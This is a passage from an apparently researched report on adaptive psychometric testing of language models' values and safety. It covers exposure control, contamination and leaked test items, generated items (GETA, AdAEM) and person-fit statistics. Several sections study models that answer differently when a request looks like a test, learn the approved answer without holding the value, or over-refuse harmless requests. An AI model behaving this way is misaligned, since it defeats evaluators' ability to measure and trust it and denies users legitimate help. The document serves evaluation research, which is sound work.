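| Cap of 35 percent | 27.9 | 95.8% | 35% | 245 |
| Progressive method | 28.0 | 94.4% | 56% | 591 |
| Both | 28.6 | 94.8% | 28% | 604 |

Using both methods added only one item per test, and the differences in correct decisions could be due to chance. Purely random selection needed 33.7 items and got only 91 percent of decisions right.

The values of k are valid only for the bank and the population in the simulation. Han notes that they must be recomputed if even one item is added or removed. New language models would cause the same problem. If they refused more than the simulated models did, items at the strict end of a refusal scale would exceed their cap. Han also describes the fade-away method, which needs no simulation. It divides each item's information by the number of times the item has appeared, so overused items gradually drop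 out. This seems well suited to language models, because one tester can easily keep the count. Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, instead use a randomised version of Sympson-Hetter on the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, with a setting that trades precision for security.

Another approach is to stratify the bank by the items' discrimination, a. In Han's example, the program sorts 90 items into three groups of 30. It takes the first three items of the test from the least discriminating group, the next three from the middle group and the last three from the most discriminating group. Within a group, it picks the item located closest to the current estimate of θ. This is meant to save the most discriminating items until that estimate has improved.

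The loss of precision depends on how much the groups differ in discrimination. Suppose their discriminations are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Nine well-placed items, three from each group, give a total information of 3.5, compared with 5.8 for nine from the most discriminating group, so the standard error is 29 percent larger. The actual loss is smaller, because an unrestricted test uses some of its most discriminating items early, while its estimates are still inaccurate. Stratifying may also suit small calibrations, because an item whose discrimination is overestimated moves into the top group at most, whereas the usual rule would select it first. However, the method needs a large bank and a fixed test length.

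Constrained test assembly handles all the requirements together. Before each item, the program assembles a complete test that includes the items already given, meets every rule on length and content, and has the most information at the current θ. It gives the best new item from this "shadow test", returns the others to the bank, and repeats the process after the answer. To control exposure, it can temporarily bar overused items. Han warns that with thousands of items the program may not find a solution within a second. The delay would annoy a human candidate but hardly matters when a language model takes longer than a second to answer.

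Any exposure control reduces precision more where the item bank has few suitable items. When Han capped exposure separately within six bands of θ, standard errors rose steeply below −1.5 and above 1.5, because there were few suitable items to choose from. A safety tester would need to write extra items for those regions, where unusually compliant models would fall.

### The computerized GRE

In November 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for American graduate schools. ETS argued that memorising questions would not help candidates, because the computer gave each person a different set.

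Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent about 20 employees to take the test once each and remember as many questions as they could. Together they recovered 70 to 80 percent of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). ETS suspended the test for a week in December 1994 and sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. In a 1998 settlement, Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and stop copying questions. But the judge found that some questions had recurred often enough to make cheating possible, according to Viadero's *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (1998).

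ETS had known about the danger. Its researchers had discussed the Sympson-Hetter method in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993). FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating* quotes court documents showing that two test developers had warned, a year before the launch, that groups might memorise parts of the bank and combine them. FairTest is not neutral, because it campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, but the documents came from ETS officials. The documents also show that ETS used a single pool of questions for the first eleven months.

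A calculation shows why about 20 people were enough. If a question's exposure rate is 20 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of 22 candidates sees it. At 5 percent, the chance is still 68 percent. ETS planned to add more pools and hundreds of new questions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995). These additions make such an operation more expensive, but one of ETS's test designers had written that no amount of exposure control could rule it out.

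### What changes with language models

Kaplan's employees had to rely on memory, but a company that runs a language model on its own servers can log every item word for word, so a single test may reveal all the items in it. If the developer then trains on an item, it passes the item on to every copy of the new model, and probably to its successors, whereas a person who learns a question has to tell others about it.

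Suppose a tester has a bank of 500 items and uses 25 per test, with every item equally likely to be chosen. After ten tests of one provider's models, the provider will have seen about 40 percent of the bank, so about ten of the 25 items in the next test will be familiar. After 50 tests, it will have seen 92 percent. If the tester instead draws every test from the same 50 sharp items, ten tests will reveal practically all of them. Exposure control therefore slows a leak considerably, but the provider still keeps every item it has received.

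Published item banks can end up in training data even if no model is tested on them. Researchers usually put their materials online so that others can check and reuse their work, as Li and colleagues did with ATLAS's calibrated banks.

Developers have a commercial interest in their models' safety scores, so a values test for language models is closer to an admission exam than to a questionnaire that people fill in for their own benefit. Han writes that personality measures do not need exposure control, which is reasonable for that kind of questionnaire but less so for a values test.

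### What models already know, and how much it changes their scores

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four published questionnaires about personality, values, moral concerns and antisocial traits. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at identifying which trait an item measures. They could also choose answers to produce a particular score. On scales of five or six points, they missed the target by 0.45 points on average, and GPT-5 missed by 0.10. Random answers would miss by about two points.

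Most of this could come from understanding the items, although the study describes it as strong contamination. An item about enjoying parties is obviously about extraversion, even to someone who has never seen the questionnaire. Recall of the wording is better evidence of exposure, and those results are weaker. Given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models produced text with an average similarity of 0.31 to the real item, about the same as a general definition of the trait (0.32). GPT-5 reached 0.56, so it probably remembers some items.

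The study did not measure whether this knowledge changes the answers models give when nobody asks for a particular score. Neither did the experiment by Okada and colleagues, which showed that models can find the flattering answer when told to make a good impression. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) found that most models were inconsistent between the classic trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley saves several people but kills one, and an equivalent dilemma about an aircraft. The models may have learned an answer to the famous version, but ordinary sensitivity to wording would produce much the same inconsistency.

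*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the prompts of the safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024 and tested 14 models on both versions in English. The average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06. It fell by 0.20 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.19 for Kimi K2, while two models improved slightly. But the new prompts were also meant to be more realistic, and half of them added an appeal to authority, so the drop combines the effects of unfamiliar and harder items. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also reports much worse results on new prompts and suggests contamination as a likely cause, but it tested filters that screen for harmful content, not the dispositions of chat models.

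The clearest causal evidence comes from arithmetic. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models, four times each, on the published wording of 100 test questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 percentage points compared with questions that had not leaked. It also rose by 19 points on rewritten versions the models had never seen, which kept the same numbers and answers. No comparable experiment on value tradeoffs seems to exist.

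### Memorising an item, learning the approved answer and acquiring the value

Training on the questions is cheating in an exam, but it is less clearly cheating in a test of values, because developers are supposed to train their models to behave well and a test item may be a good example of that. Whether such training is a problem depends on what the model learned from the item.

A model that has memorised the request for a fake doctor's note refuses it but will forge a letter from a landlord. A model that has learned the approved answer refuses any request that looks like a test of forgery, but produces a false document when the task comes up halfway through a long office job. A model that has acquired the value refuses in all three cases. Its θ has gone up because its behaviour has changed, so a higher estimate from the test is correct.

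Memorised items can badly distort the result of a short adaptive test. Suppose a model at θ = 0 takes ten items with a = 1.5 and b = 0, and has memorised the keyed answer to three of them. It gives the keyed answer to those three and to about half of the other seven. That makes about 6.5 keyed answers in total, which raises the estimate of θ to 0.41. The items an adaptive test uses most are also the most likely to leak.

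New items on the same topic would expose a model that had memorised the old ones, but not a model that had learned the approved answer, because that model would recognise the new items too. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that high scores on widely used safety benchmarks depend heavily on openly alarming words in the prompts. This suggests that many models have learned to refuse requests that sound harmful, which is not quite the same as being unwilling to cause harm. A tester has to observe a model in situations that do not resemble the test to find out whether it holds the value or has only learned the approved answer.

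### Remedies, and the case for publishing the items

Rewording items is the easiest remedy and probably the least effective. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, about three quarters of the benefit of a leak remained after rewording, although the estimate is imprecise (50 to 113 percent). They also cite an earlier comparison of 20 ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that preserved the meaning significantly improved resistance to contamination across all the benchmarks. Rewording a dilemma can also change its location, so the new version needs recalibrating.

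A private bank keeps items off the web, which prevents accidental training on them. It also helps testers detect training on public items. If a model scores much better on public items than on private ones that were equally hard for earlier models, a likely explanation is that it trained on the public ones. But the bank is no longer private once the tester sends it to a provider.

Retiring items deals with this directly. The strictest rule is never to send the same provider an item twice. A bank of 500 items would then last for 20 tests of 25 items, after which the tester would need to build and calibrate a new one. A looser rule could allow several uses of ordinary items but retire the items that best distinguish between models sooner, since leaking those does the most damage.

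The most complete protection is to run the test where the provider cannot see it. This is easy for models with downloadable weights, which testers can run on their own computers. For other models, testers have to rely on the provider's promise not to keep the prompts, or persuade the provider to run the model on hardware that an independent party controls. Hiding the test still does not protect against a model that has learned the approved answer from other sources.

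Keeping items secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. ETS told New York's state senate that the GRE used many pools of questions at once, which was not true at the time. FairTest complained that nobody outside ETS could verify its later assurances either. New York's "truth-in-testing" law gave candidates access to past questions, and the state later extended part of it to adaptive exams. According to FairTest's *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing*, the exam makers went to court and threatened to cancel many test sessions in the state.

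The argument for openness is stronger for values than for algebra, because people may reasonably disagree about whether a dilemma sets honesty against kindness, or which answer expresses which value. A tester who keeps both the items and the scoring rules secret is asking the public to trust its moral judgement as well as its statistics.

A partial solution is to publish the scoring rules and all retired items, and let independent reviewers inspect the active ones in confidence. Before testing, the tester could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the item bank, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an item. Once the items became public, anyone could use the code to check that none had changed.

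## Writing new items during the test

A fixed item bank becomes less useful as its items leak and newer models pass more of them. An adaptive test could write new items as it runs, at whatever level suits the model being tested. But choosing an item well depends on knowing its location b and discrimination a, which are estimated from models' responses, and a new item has no responses yet. The test has to estimate these properties as it runs, often from the same few models that it is measuring.

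### Templates and language models

In automatic item generation, a program writes test items, traditionally by filling in templates. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has at least 25 handwritten templates for each of nine social categories, and each template produces 175 questions on average. Items from one template differ only in details, so a tester can reasonably guess a new item's properties from those of other items from that template. A language model can write more varied items without a template, but the tester then has less reason to trust such a guess.

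Exam makers usually generate items before the test and have people check them. According to *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment* (2025), the Duolingo English Test uses automatically generated item banks that people have reviewed in several stages. When a test generates items while it runs, people have no time to review them this way.

### How GETA works

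*Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents GETA, the most developed test of this kind for language models. Its generator, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, writes items to match requested values of a and b. One estimator infers an item's actual a and b from the models' answers to it, and a second infers a model's θ from its answers and the items' properties.

Both estimators are variational. Instead of searching for the best a and b for each item separately, Jiang and colleagues train a small neural network that turns any set of answers into a probability distribution over a and b. They train it together with the θ estimator and the generator, by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the items' wording x and the models' answers y:

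log p(x, y) ≥ E[log p(y | θ, a, b)] + E[log p(x | a, b)] − KL(a, b) − KL(θ)

The term with y rewards estimates that predict the answers through the 2PL curve. The term with x rewards the generator for producing the right wording from a given a and b. The two KL terms penalise estimates that are far from a bell curve, which keeps the estimates finite when there are few answers. Once trained, the network can estimate a new item's properties immediately, without refitting everything.

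The test then runs as follows:

1. Give each model 50 existing items of medium difficulty and estimate its θ.
2. For each model, request 100 new items with b equal to its current θ and a fairly high a.
3. Have all the models answer every new item four times, and estimate the items' actual properties.
4. Update the model's θ with the ten items that came closest to the request.
5. Save the items that missed by more than 0.5, labelled with their actual properties. Retrain the generator on them once there are enough.
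6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten rounds.

Step 5 makes good use of failed items, because an item that turns out much harder than requested is still a correct example of a harder item.

In one bias test, Mistral Medium had a θ of 0.76 after two rounds. GETA then tried to generate items at that level. One was a question about whether "teenagers" or "seniors" better completed a sentence about a woman in her thirties going to a club. Its location, estimated from the models' answers, was 1.21, which was close enough to use. Mistral Medium chose neither option, which is the keyed answer on bias items. Another item from the same round had a location of 1.83 and went into the retraining set. After this round, Mistral Medium's θ rose to 0.94, and GETA tried to generate the next items at that level. The final θ was 0.51.

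The generator can adjust an item's difficulty on request. Jiang and colleagues requested 500 bias items at 25 difficulty levels and measured how difficult they were for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Requested and measured difficulty correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. When GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 without fine-tuning generated the items, each given ten examples, the correlations ranged from −0.44 to 0.11. Asking a strong model for a harder item therefore does not seem to work.

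A correlation of 0.92 is still not very precise. The existing bias items had locations from about −4.4 to 5.4, and if the same correlation held over that range, the typical error would be about one unit. This is probably why GETA generates 100 items to get ten usable ones.

### Estimating an item from eight models

GETA's experiment used only eight models, so each new item's properties were estimated from eight respondents' answers. Most of Özdemir's calibrations failed even with 40 respondents. The bell-curve penalty prevents the estimation from failing outright, but it doesn't make up for the missing data.

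The discriminations look particularly doubtful. Jiang and colleagues report the properties of eleven bias items, and for ten of them discrimination (a) follows a smooth curve when plotted against difficulty (b). It rises from 3.26 at b = 0.31 to 3.64 at b = 2.93, then falls to 3.14 at b = 5.05. The reported ethics and toxicity items show similar patterns. If a measured how sharply each item separates models, it should vary between items of the same difficulty.

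This is probably because the item estimator takes into account how many answers were good but not which models gave them. Its network has no positional embedding, the usual way of marking where each input belongs. If so, an item that only the four strictest models pass gets the same a as an item that four random models pass, and requesting a high a would not help avoid vague or garbled items.

Another problem is that a model's own answers affect the estimated location of the items used to measure it. Suppose four of the other seven models pass an item. If the tested model also passes, the pass rate is 63 percent. If it fails, the rate is 50 percent and the item looks harder. Failing a harder item lowers θ less, so the model's failure partly offsets its own effect on θ. This would hardly matter with hundreds of models, but with eight, the tester should leave out the tested model's answers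 when estimating the items used to score it.

### How much the generator adds

Jiang and colleagues started from 15,000 existing items, 5,000 each on bias, ethics and toxicity. They tested eight models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 2. They compared GETA's scores with two public safety leaderboards, with unseen items of the same kind, and with "out-of-distribution" datasets that test the same values in different formats.

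They rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relationship at all. They also removed parts of GETA to see what each contributed:

| Version | Leaderboards | Unseen items | Out-of-distribution items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.793 | 0.875 |
| Generator never retrained | 0.866 | 0.949 | 0.790 | 0.868 |
| Fixed bank instead of generator | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
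| No variational estimation | 0.431 | 0.527 | 0.505 | 0.488 |
| Neither generator nor variational estimation | 0.643 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.759 |

Most of the improvement comes from variational estimation, which raises the overall figure from 0.759 to 0.859 on a fixed bank. Adding the generator then raises it only to 0.875. Without variational estimation, adding the generator lowers the figure to 0.488, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about −0.02. The generator probably learns from badly estimated items and then writes more of them.

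The small overall gain comes only from bias, one of the three subjects. The generator raises validity on bias from 0.820 to 0.916, but lowers it from 0.911 to 0.890 on ethics and from 0.845 to 0.820 on toxicity. The version with a fixed item bank does better on out-of-distribution items, which best show whether a score generalises.

The comparison with unseen items also favours GETA, because GETA's own generator wrote those items and other language models then reworded them. The average of the other two columns alone is 0.841 for the full version and 0.849 for the fixed bank.

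These differences are small, and there are too few models for them to mean much. On toxicity, the ordinary correlation with the leaderboards was 0.58, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.95. Judging by their width, the leaderboard intervals are based on only five models.

Jiang and colleagues also had five people compare the models' responses. GETA's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.83 on bias, 0.93 on commonsense ethics and 0.95 on toxicity. The correlations for an older adaptive test with a fixed item bank were 0.74, 0.92 and 0.96. For the full static test, the correlation on commonsense ethics was −0.89. This is probably a sign error, because the static test's scores for the eight models correlate at 0.84 with GETA's.

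### 150 items or 8,000

Jiang and colleagues write that GETA needs only about 150 items. That counts only the items used to score each model, which are 50 initial items and ten from each of ten rounds. Every model also has to answer the items written for the other models and the items that GETA rejects.

GETA writes 100 items per model per round, so ten rounds with eight models produce 8,000 new items. Each model answers every item four times, which makes 32,000 answers per model and 256,000 in total. Running a model four times on all 5,000 existing items for one subject takes 20,000 answers, so GETA needs 60 percent more answers per model than the full benchmark, in addition to the answers used to train it. Jiang and colleagues report five sets of scores, because ethics has three parts. If each set came from a separate run, the total would be about 1.28 million answers.

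The paper's cost appendix doesn't include any of this. It counts only training, which took under an hour per component on one A100 (a data-centre GPU), and concludes that GETA is clearly affordable. But the appendix does support the larger item count. It reports two or three retrainings on average, each after collecting 640 items that missed their target, which would be impossible if GETA wrote only 100 items per round in total.

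The cost may still be modest. At the price Spagliardi and colleagues paid for multiple-choice answers, 256,000 answers would cost about $70. GETA's answers are longer, so they cost more, and many need another language model to score them.

The more serious objection is that GETA doesn't use most of the evidence it collects. Each model answers 8,000 new items whose properties GETA has estimated, but GETA calculates the model's θ from only 100 of them. Using all 8,000 would require no further answers and should give a more precise estimate. Choosing items adaptively doesn't reduce the number of answers collected if every model has to answer all the items anyway.

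A tester could avoid generating new items for every model by reusing them on later models, but the saved items would then form an ordinary fixed bank, which can leak.

### When "harder" changes its meaning

In GETA, an item is harder if fewer models give the keyed answer. One way to write a harder item is therefore to make the keyed answer a bad one, whereas a harder item in an algebra exam still has a correct answer.

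The hardest bias item that Jiang and colleagues print (b = 5.05) asks whether "the CEO" or "the janitor" better fits a sentence about someone who was cold and formal with his subordinates. GPT-4 chose the CEO because CEOs typically have subordinates. This is sensible, but GETA counts any choice as biased, so a model can pass only by declining to choose. The hardest items will therefore tend to be those where choosing is most reasonable.

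Toxicity has a similar problem. One generated item (difficulty b = 3.55) is a request to explain how robots can be used for cyber attacks and give a recent example. GPT-4 described botnets and failed. Llama 2 7B, which had the best toxicity score of the eight models, refused and passed. Newspapers regularly publish this kind of information, so the top of the scale may reward excessive refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that excessive refusal goes together with refusing harmful requests.

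The answer key for ethics items may be wrong. For questions about whether an action is acceptable, GETA gets the key from a classifier that was right on 89 percent of an ordinary test set and 66 percent of a harder one. If the key is wrong on 10 percent of items and a good model judges 90 percent of items correctly, half of the items that the model appears to fail will have a wrong key. A generator that looks for items that good models fail will therefore find many items with wrong keys.

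Some evidence suggests that the generated items measure something different from the originals. The static test ranked Llama 2 7B last on bias, and GETA ranked it first. Harder items alone can't explain this, because on the 2PL curve a model with a higher θ is more likely to pass any given item, easy or hard. Some of the change came from estimation, since the older adaptive test ranked the model fifth using the original items. GETA's ranking may still be the better one, as it agrees with the leaderboards.

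Such drift can occur even when scores are consistent. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) found that tests written by ChatGPT were about as reliable as desired, but differed from expert-validated tests in how many traits they measured and how much information they gave.

The simplest safeguard is to have people choose the best answer to each of a sample of the hardest items without seeing the key. If they often disagree with the key, the test has gone past the point where a higher θ is better.

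### AdAEM and questions that divide models

GETA is designed to match items to each model's level. In *AdAEM*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2025) instead look for questions on which models express different values. They argue that existing questions are so generic that well-trained models all give similar answers.

AdAEM starts from general topics, such as overwork or renewable energy. It chooses the topic with the highest value of

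Q + √(2 ln B / C)

where Q is the average score of the questions the topic has produced so far, B is the total number of rounds, and C is how often AdAEM has tried the topic. The second term gives neglected topics a chance. Language models then write new questions on the chosen topic, and a group of cheap models helps to refine them. AdAEM looks for opinions that clearly express one model's values and differ from the other models' opinions, then rewrites the question to make such opinions more likely. A group of stronger models gives the finished question its score.

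The score rises when the models' answers express different values, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all the models express the same values. It also rises when the values in the answers differ from those in the question. This is meant to counter loaded questions, which can lead models to repeat the question's values, but it could also penalise a model that sincerely agrees with the question.

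Duan and colleagues used the resulting benchmark of 12,310 questions, based on Schwartz's ten values, to compare 16 models. One question asks whether limits on campaign finance would reduce the political influence of private wealth. *AdAEM* appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

AdAEM adapts its questions to a group of models, not to the model being tested, and it doesn't estimate a or b. Its scores are also hard to interpret as tradeoffs, because a classifier credits a model with every value that appears in its reasons, whether the model supports or opposes the proposal. Two models could reach opposite conclusions and both get credit for security. A model that mentions security and freedom gets credit for both without having to choose between them.

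AdAEM's final score for each value is a model's win rate against the other models, so it changes when the comparison group changes. Because AdAEM selects questions that make models disagree, its results will exaggerate how much models differ in ordinary use. This bias is acceptable for finding where models differ, but not for estimating how often they do.

No direct successor to GETA seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest relative is probably *ProEval* (2026), which uses past results to predict which topics a new model will fail on and can have another AI write very hard questions about them. It reports needing up to 65 times fewer questions. It is designed to find failures and estimate performance, not to measure values.

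### The generator's own influence

A language model that writes dilemmas can favour one side without stating a false fact, for example by giving the honest option a worse consequence every time. This is harder to notice when the same model also judges the answers. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o wrote questions about conflicting values and judged the answers of ten other models. Its judgements on a standard values questionnaire correlated at 0.87 with the models' ratings of themselves. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge, but it doesn't test whether the questions GPT-4o wrote were slanted.

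Changing the generator is a more direct check. Jiang and colleagues tested three models twice, with generators based on Llama 3 and on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini:

| Model tested | θ with Llama 3 generator | θ with Phi-3 generator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.50 | 2.90 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.36 | −0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | −1.13 | −0.87 |

The models' ranking stayed the same, and Phi-3 Mini did worse when the items were generated by a model from its own family, so there is no sign of favouritism. Jiang and colleagues also report no significant difference in the relative scores. But Phi-3 Mini's lead over GPT-3.5 shrank from 1.49 to 0.01, a large change. Repeating the test with the same generator would show how much of that change was due to chance.

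### Putting different items on one scale

The same table shows why generated tests need a common scale. A developer who saw Llama 2 7B fall from 4.50 to 2.90 between two tests might conclude that the model had become less safe, although only the generator had changed. Scores within one GETA run are comparable because all the models answer the same items, but scores from separate runs are comparable only if something links the runs.

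GETA's 50 initial items could provide the link if every test used the same 50, but those items would then be the most likely to leak. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) is about a related problem that exam boards face as they keep adding items to their banks.

A tester can avoid this problem by giving the new items to old models. The tester can keep a few dozen downloadable models as a permanent reference group and use each generated item only once. The reference models should cover the whole range of θ and come from different developers. Each item then requires a few dozen sets of answers, but no provider sees it in advance.

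Value tradeoffs with a price would be easier to generate. The generator could write the story and leave the payment blank, and the test would fill in the amount, which sets the item's location. Because a new story can still change the price the model accepts, the test should make several offers within each story and compare the prices across stories.

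## Detecting answers changed by the test itself

The methods described so far take a model's answers at face value. But a model might refuse a request because it looks like part of a test, or because it has just refused a similar one. The estimate of θ is then wrong. Exam boards have a similar problem with candidates who cheat, guess or lose concentration, and one way they look for these candidates is to examine the pattern of their answers.

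### Person fit

Person fit is how probable a respondent's whole pattern of answers is, given its estimated θ. Suppose a test has five items, each with a = 1.5 and refusal as the keyed answer. Two models each refuse three of the five requests. Because the items are equally discriminating, both models get the same θ, about 1.

| Request | Location b | Probability of refusal at θ = 1 | Model A | Model B |
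|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake passport | −1.5 | 0.98 | Refuses | Complies |
| Fake bank statement | −0.5 | 0.90 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Fake doctor's note | 0.5 | 0.68 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Fake reference from a landlord | 1.5 | 0.32 | Complies | Complies |
| Made-up excuse for missing a party | 2.5 | 0.10 | Complies | Refuses |

Model A's pattern has a probability of 0.37, and Model B's 0.0009. Model B forges passports but won't make up an excuse for missing a party, so average strictness alone probably doesn't explain its answers.

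The most popular measure of person fit, l_z, starts from the logarithm of this probability:

l = Σ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

where xⱼ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the value expected at that θ and divides by the standard deviation:

l_z = (l − E) / √V

E = Σ [Pⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

V = Σ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) · [ln(Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ))]²

Large negative values of l_z are suspicious. In the example, E is −1.99 and V is 1.43, so Model A, with l = −1.00, has l_z = 0.8, and Model B, with l = −7.00, has l_z = −4.2.

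If θ is known and the test is long, l_z roughly follows a standard bell curve for ordinary respondents, so only about 5 percent of them fall below −1.64. In practice, the tester estimates θ from the same answers. According to *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), Snijders showed in 2001 that l_z then no longer follows the standard curve. The estimate is fitted to the answers, so a strange pattern tends to look less strange than it is. A threshold based on the l_z values of real or simulated respondents is safer.

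### An audit with cautious models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit on 196 items from HarmBench. They used prompts to make models unusually cautious, either throughout the test or only on some items. They set the threshold at −0.87, which flagged 10 percent of 171 ordinary models, rather than at the −1.28 expected from a standard normal distribution.

Person fit flagged 90 percent of runs in which a model was cautious about only one category of harm, and 97 percent of runs in which a particular phrase triggered the caution. It flagged only 35 percent of runs in which the model was cautious throughout. This is expected, because a model that refuses more of everything looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. For the same reason, person fit would probably miss a model that gives the socially desirable answer to every item.

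These figures are encouraging but imprecise. Each is based on about 30 runs, so the true rate behind the 90 percent could plausibly be between 75 and 97 percent. In addition, the caution came from prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had learned during training to vary its answers might be harder to catch.

A flag is also weak evidence by itself. If five models in 100 were selectively cautious, the test would flag four or five of them, along with nine or ten ordinary ones. In a test of values, a strange pattern has many innocent explanations. The model might be strict about medical paperwork because of its developer's policy, it might have memorised some of the items, or it might have consistent values that a single θ describes badly.

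### Comparison with an earlier estimate

Caution throughout a test is easier to detect if the tester has an earlier estimate of the model's θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave the models a 40-item test and flagged any run in which θ had moved by more than the smallest change such a test can reliably detect. This caught 84 percent of the runs with caution throughout, where the median shift was 1.69 units. Selective caution moved θ by only 0.24 to 0.35 units, so the check is much less useful for detecting it. Using both checks would have flagged 94 to 97 percent of runs of every kind, but would also give more false alarms.

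The comparison works only if the earlier answers were honest. If a model is equally cautious in every test, its θ stays the same and the comparison detects nothing. A large shift can also be genuine, since the developer may have retrained the model to refuse more. The comparison is therefore most useful when the developer says the model has not changed.

Comparing individual answers is more sensitive than comparing θ. Among 8,911 pairs of models, a 40-item test could not separate 41 pairs by θ on any benchmark, yet the models in those pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across the eight benchmarks. But comparing answers requires using the same items both times. An adaptive test may choose different items the second time, and repeating items gives the provider another chance to record them.

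### Why an adaptive test hides the evidence

Model B stood out because it gave surprising answers to two items, one that nearly every model at its level refuses and one that few refuse. An adaptive test mostly uses items with P near 0.5 instead, where neither answer is surprising. At exactly 0.5, ln P equals ln(1 − P) and the item adds nothing to V. If every item had P = 0.5, V would be zero and l_z would be undefined.

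Bergstrom (1990), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, pointed out that items a respondent is equally likely to answer either way leave no basis for the usual analysis of fit. Dünya (2024), in *Adapting the Person Fit Analysis*, explains that the standard measures of fit are less powerful in adaptive tests because the tests are short and each respondent sees items from a narrow range of difficulty.

Suppose a model refuses a third of requests because they look like a test, and otherwise behaves as usual. An adaptive test moves towards the level at which the model refuses half the items, which is 0.73 units above its true θ when a = 1.5. From then on, the answers are an ordinary mix of refusals and compliance, and the test gives the wrong θ with a small standard error.

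The range of difficulty affects detection even in a long test. Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, simulated an exam of 121 questions. For candidates with θ = −1, they marked 24 randomly chosen answers correct, as if the candidates had cheated on them. When difficulties ranged from −2.7 to 2.7, l_z detected 72 percent of these candidates. When no question was harder than 0, it detected only 2 percent, which was below the 5 percent false-positive rate, so correct answers to easy questions made the candidates look, if anything, more normal.

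### Methods that use the order of the answers

An adaptive test does record the order of the answers, which can reveal a change partway through. van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000), in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, describe a cumulative sum that detects runs of unexpected answers. After each answer, the tester updates two totals:

C⁺ = max(0, C⁺ + (x − P) / N)

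C⁻ = min(0, C⁻ + (x − P) / N)

Here N is the length of the test. Each total returns to zero when the surprises cancel out, so only a sustained run in one direction makes it large. If a model refuses six even-odds requests in a row in a 20-item test, C⁺ rises by 6 × 0.5 / 20, or 0.15. Six refusals in a row will sometimes happen by chance, so the tester has to find a threshold by simulation. The thresholds in van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer's simulations were similar at every θ, so one threshold can serve all respondents.

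*CUSUM-Based Person-Fit Statistics for Adaptive Testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2001) starts from the finding that the usual distributions of person-fit statistics do not apply to adaptive tests. But in another study, whose items had several ordered scores instead of two, the person-fit statistic l_z stayed close to a standard normal distribution even in adaptive tests. Testers could therefore consider scoring full refusal, partial help and full help separately.

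Change-point tests look for a point where θ seems to change. *Person Fit Analysis in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Sinharay, 2016) proposes three such measures for adaptive tests. The basic idea is to split the answers at each possible point, estimate θ before and after it, and see whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

This works only for large changes. If a 20-item test is split into two halves of ten well-placed items with a = 1.5, each half has a standard error of about 0.42. The difference between the halves then has a standard error of 0.60, so θ would have to shift by about 1.2 units to be detectable. The shift must be even larger if the tester searches for the best place to split the test. A shift as large as the median one in the audit could be detectable if it began halfway through the test, but not if it began with the first item.

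Bergstrom suggests a simpler check, comparing the percentage of keyed answers with the percentage expected from the items' locations. The tester has to calculate the expected percentage from the θ estimates made during the test, because with equally discriminating items, the final maximum-likelihood estimate makes the expected and observed percentages equal however the model answered.

### Adding easy and hard items

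A more direct remedy is to add a few items far from the model's level. Suppose a tester adds six items to a 20-item adaptive test, three that the model is expected to refuse 95 percent of the time and three that it is expected to refuse 5 percent of the time. If a = 1.5, these items lie about two units below and above its estimated θ.

The six extra items make the test 30 percent longer but together give only slightly more information about θ than one well-placed item. If they instead replace six of the original 20 items, the test stays the same length but the standard error rises by about 15 percent.

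A simple check is to flag any model that gives two or more surprising answers to the six extra items. If the estimate of θ is accurate, an ordinary model would be flagged only 3 percent of the time. The model that refuses one in three requests because they look like tests would be flagged about 40 percent of the time. Its rate would rise to about two thirds if all six items were ones it should rarely refuse, because false caution can be detected only where refusals are unusual. But that version would miss a model that complies with requests it should refuse, so the tester has to decide which distortion matters more.

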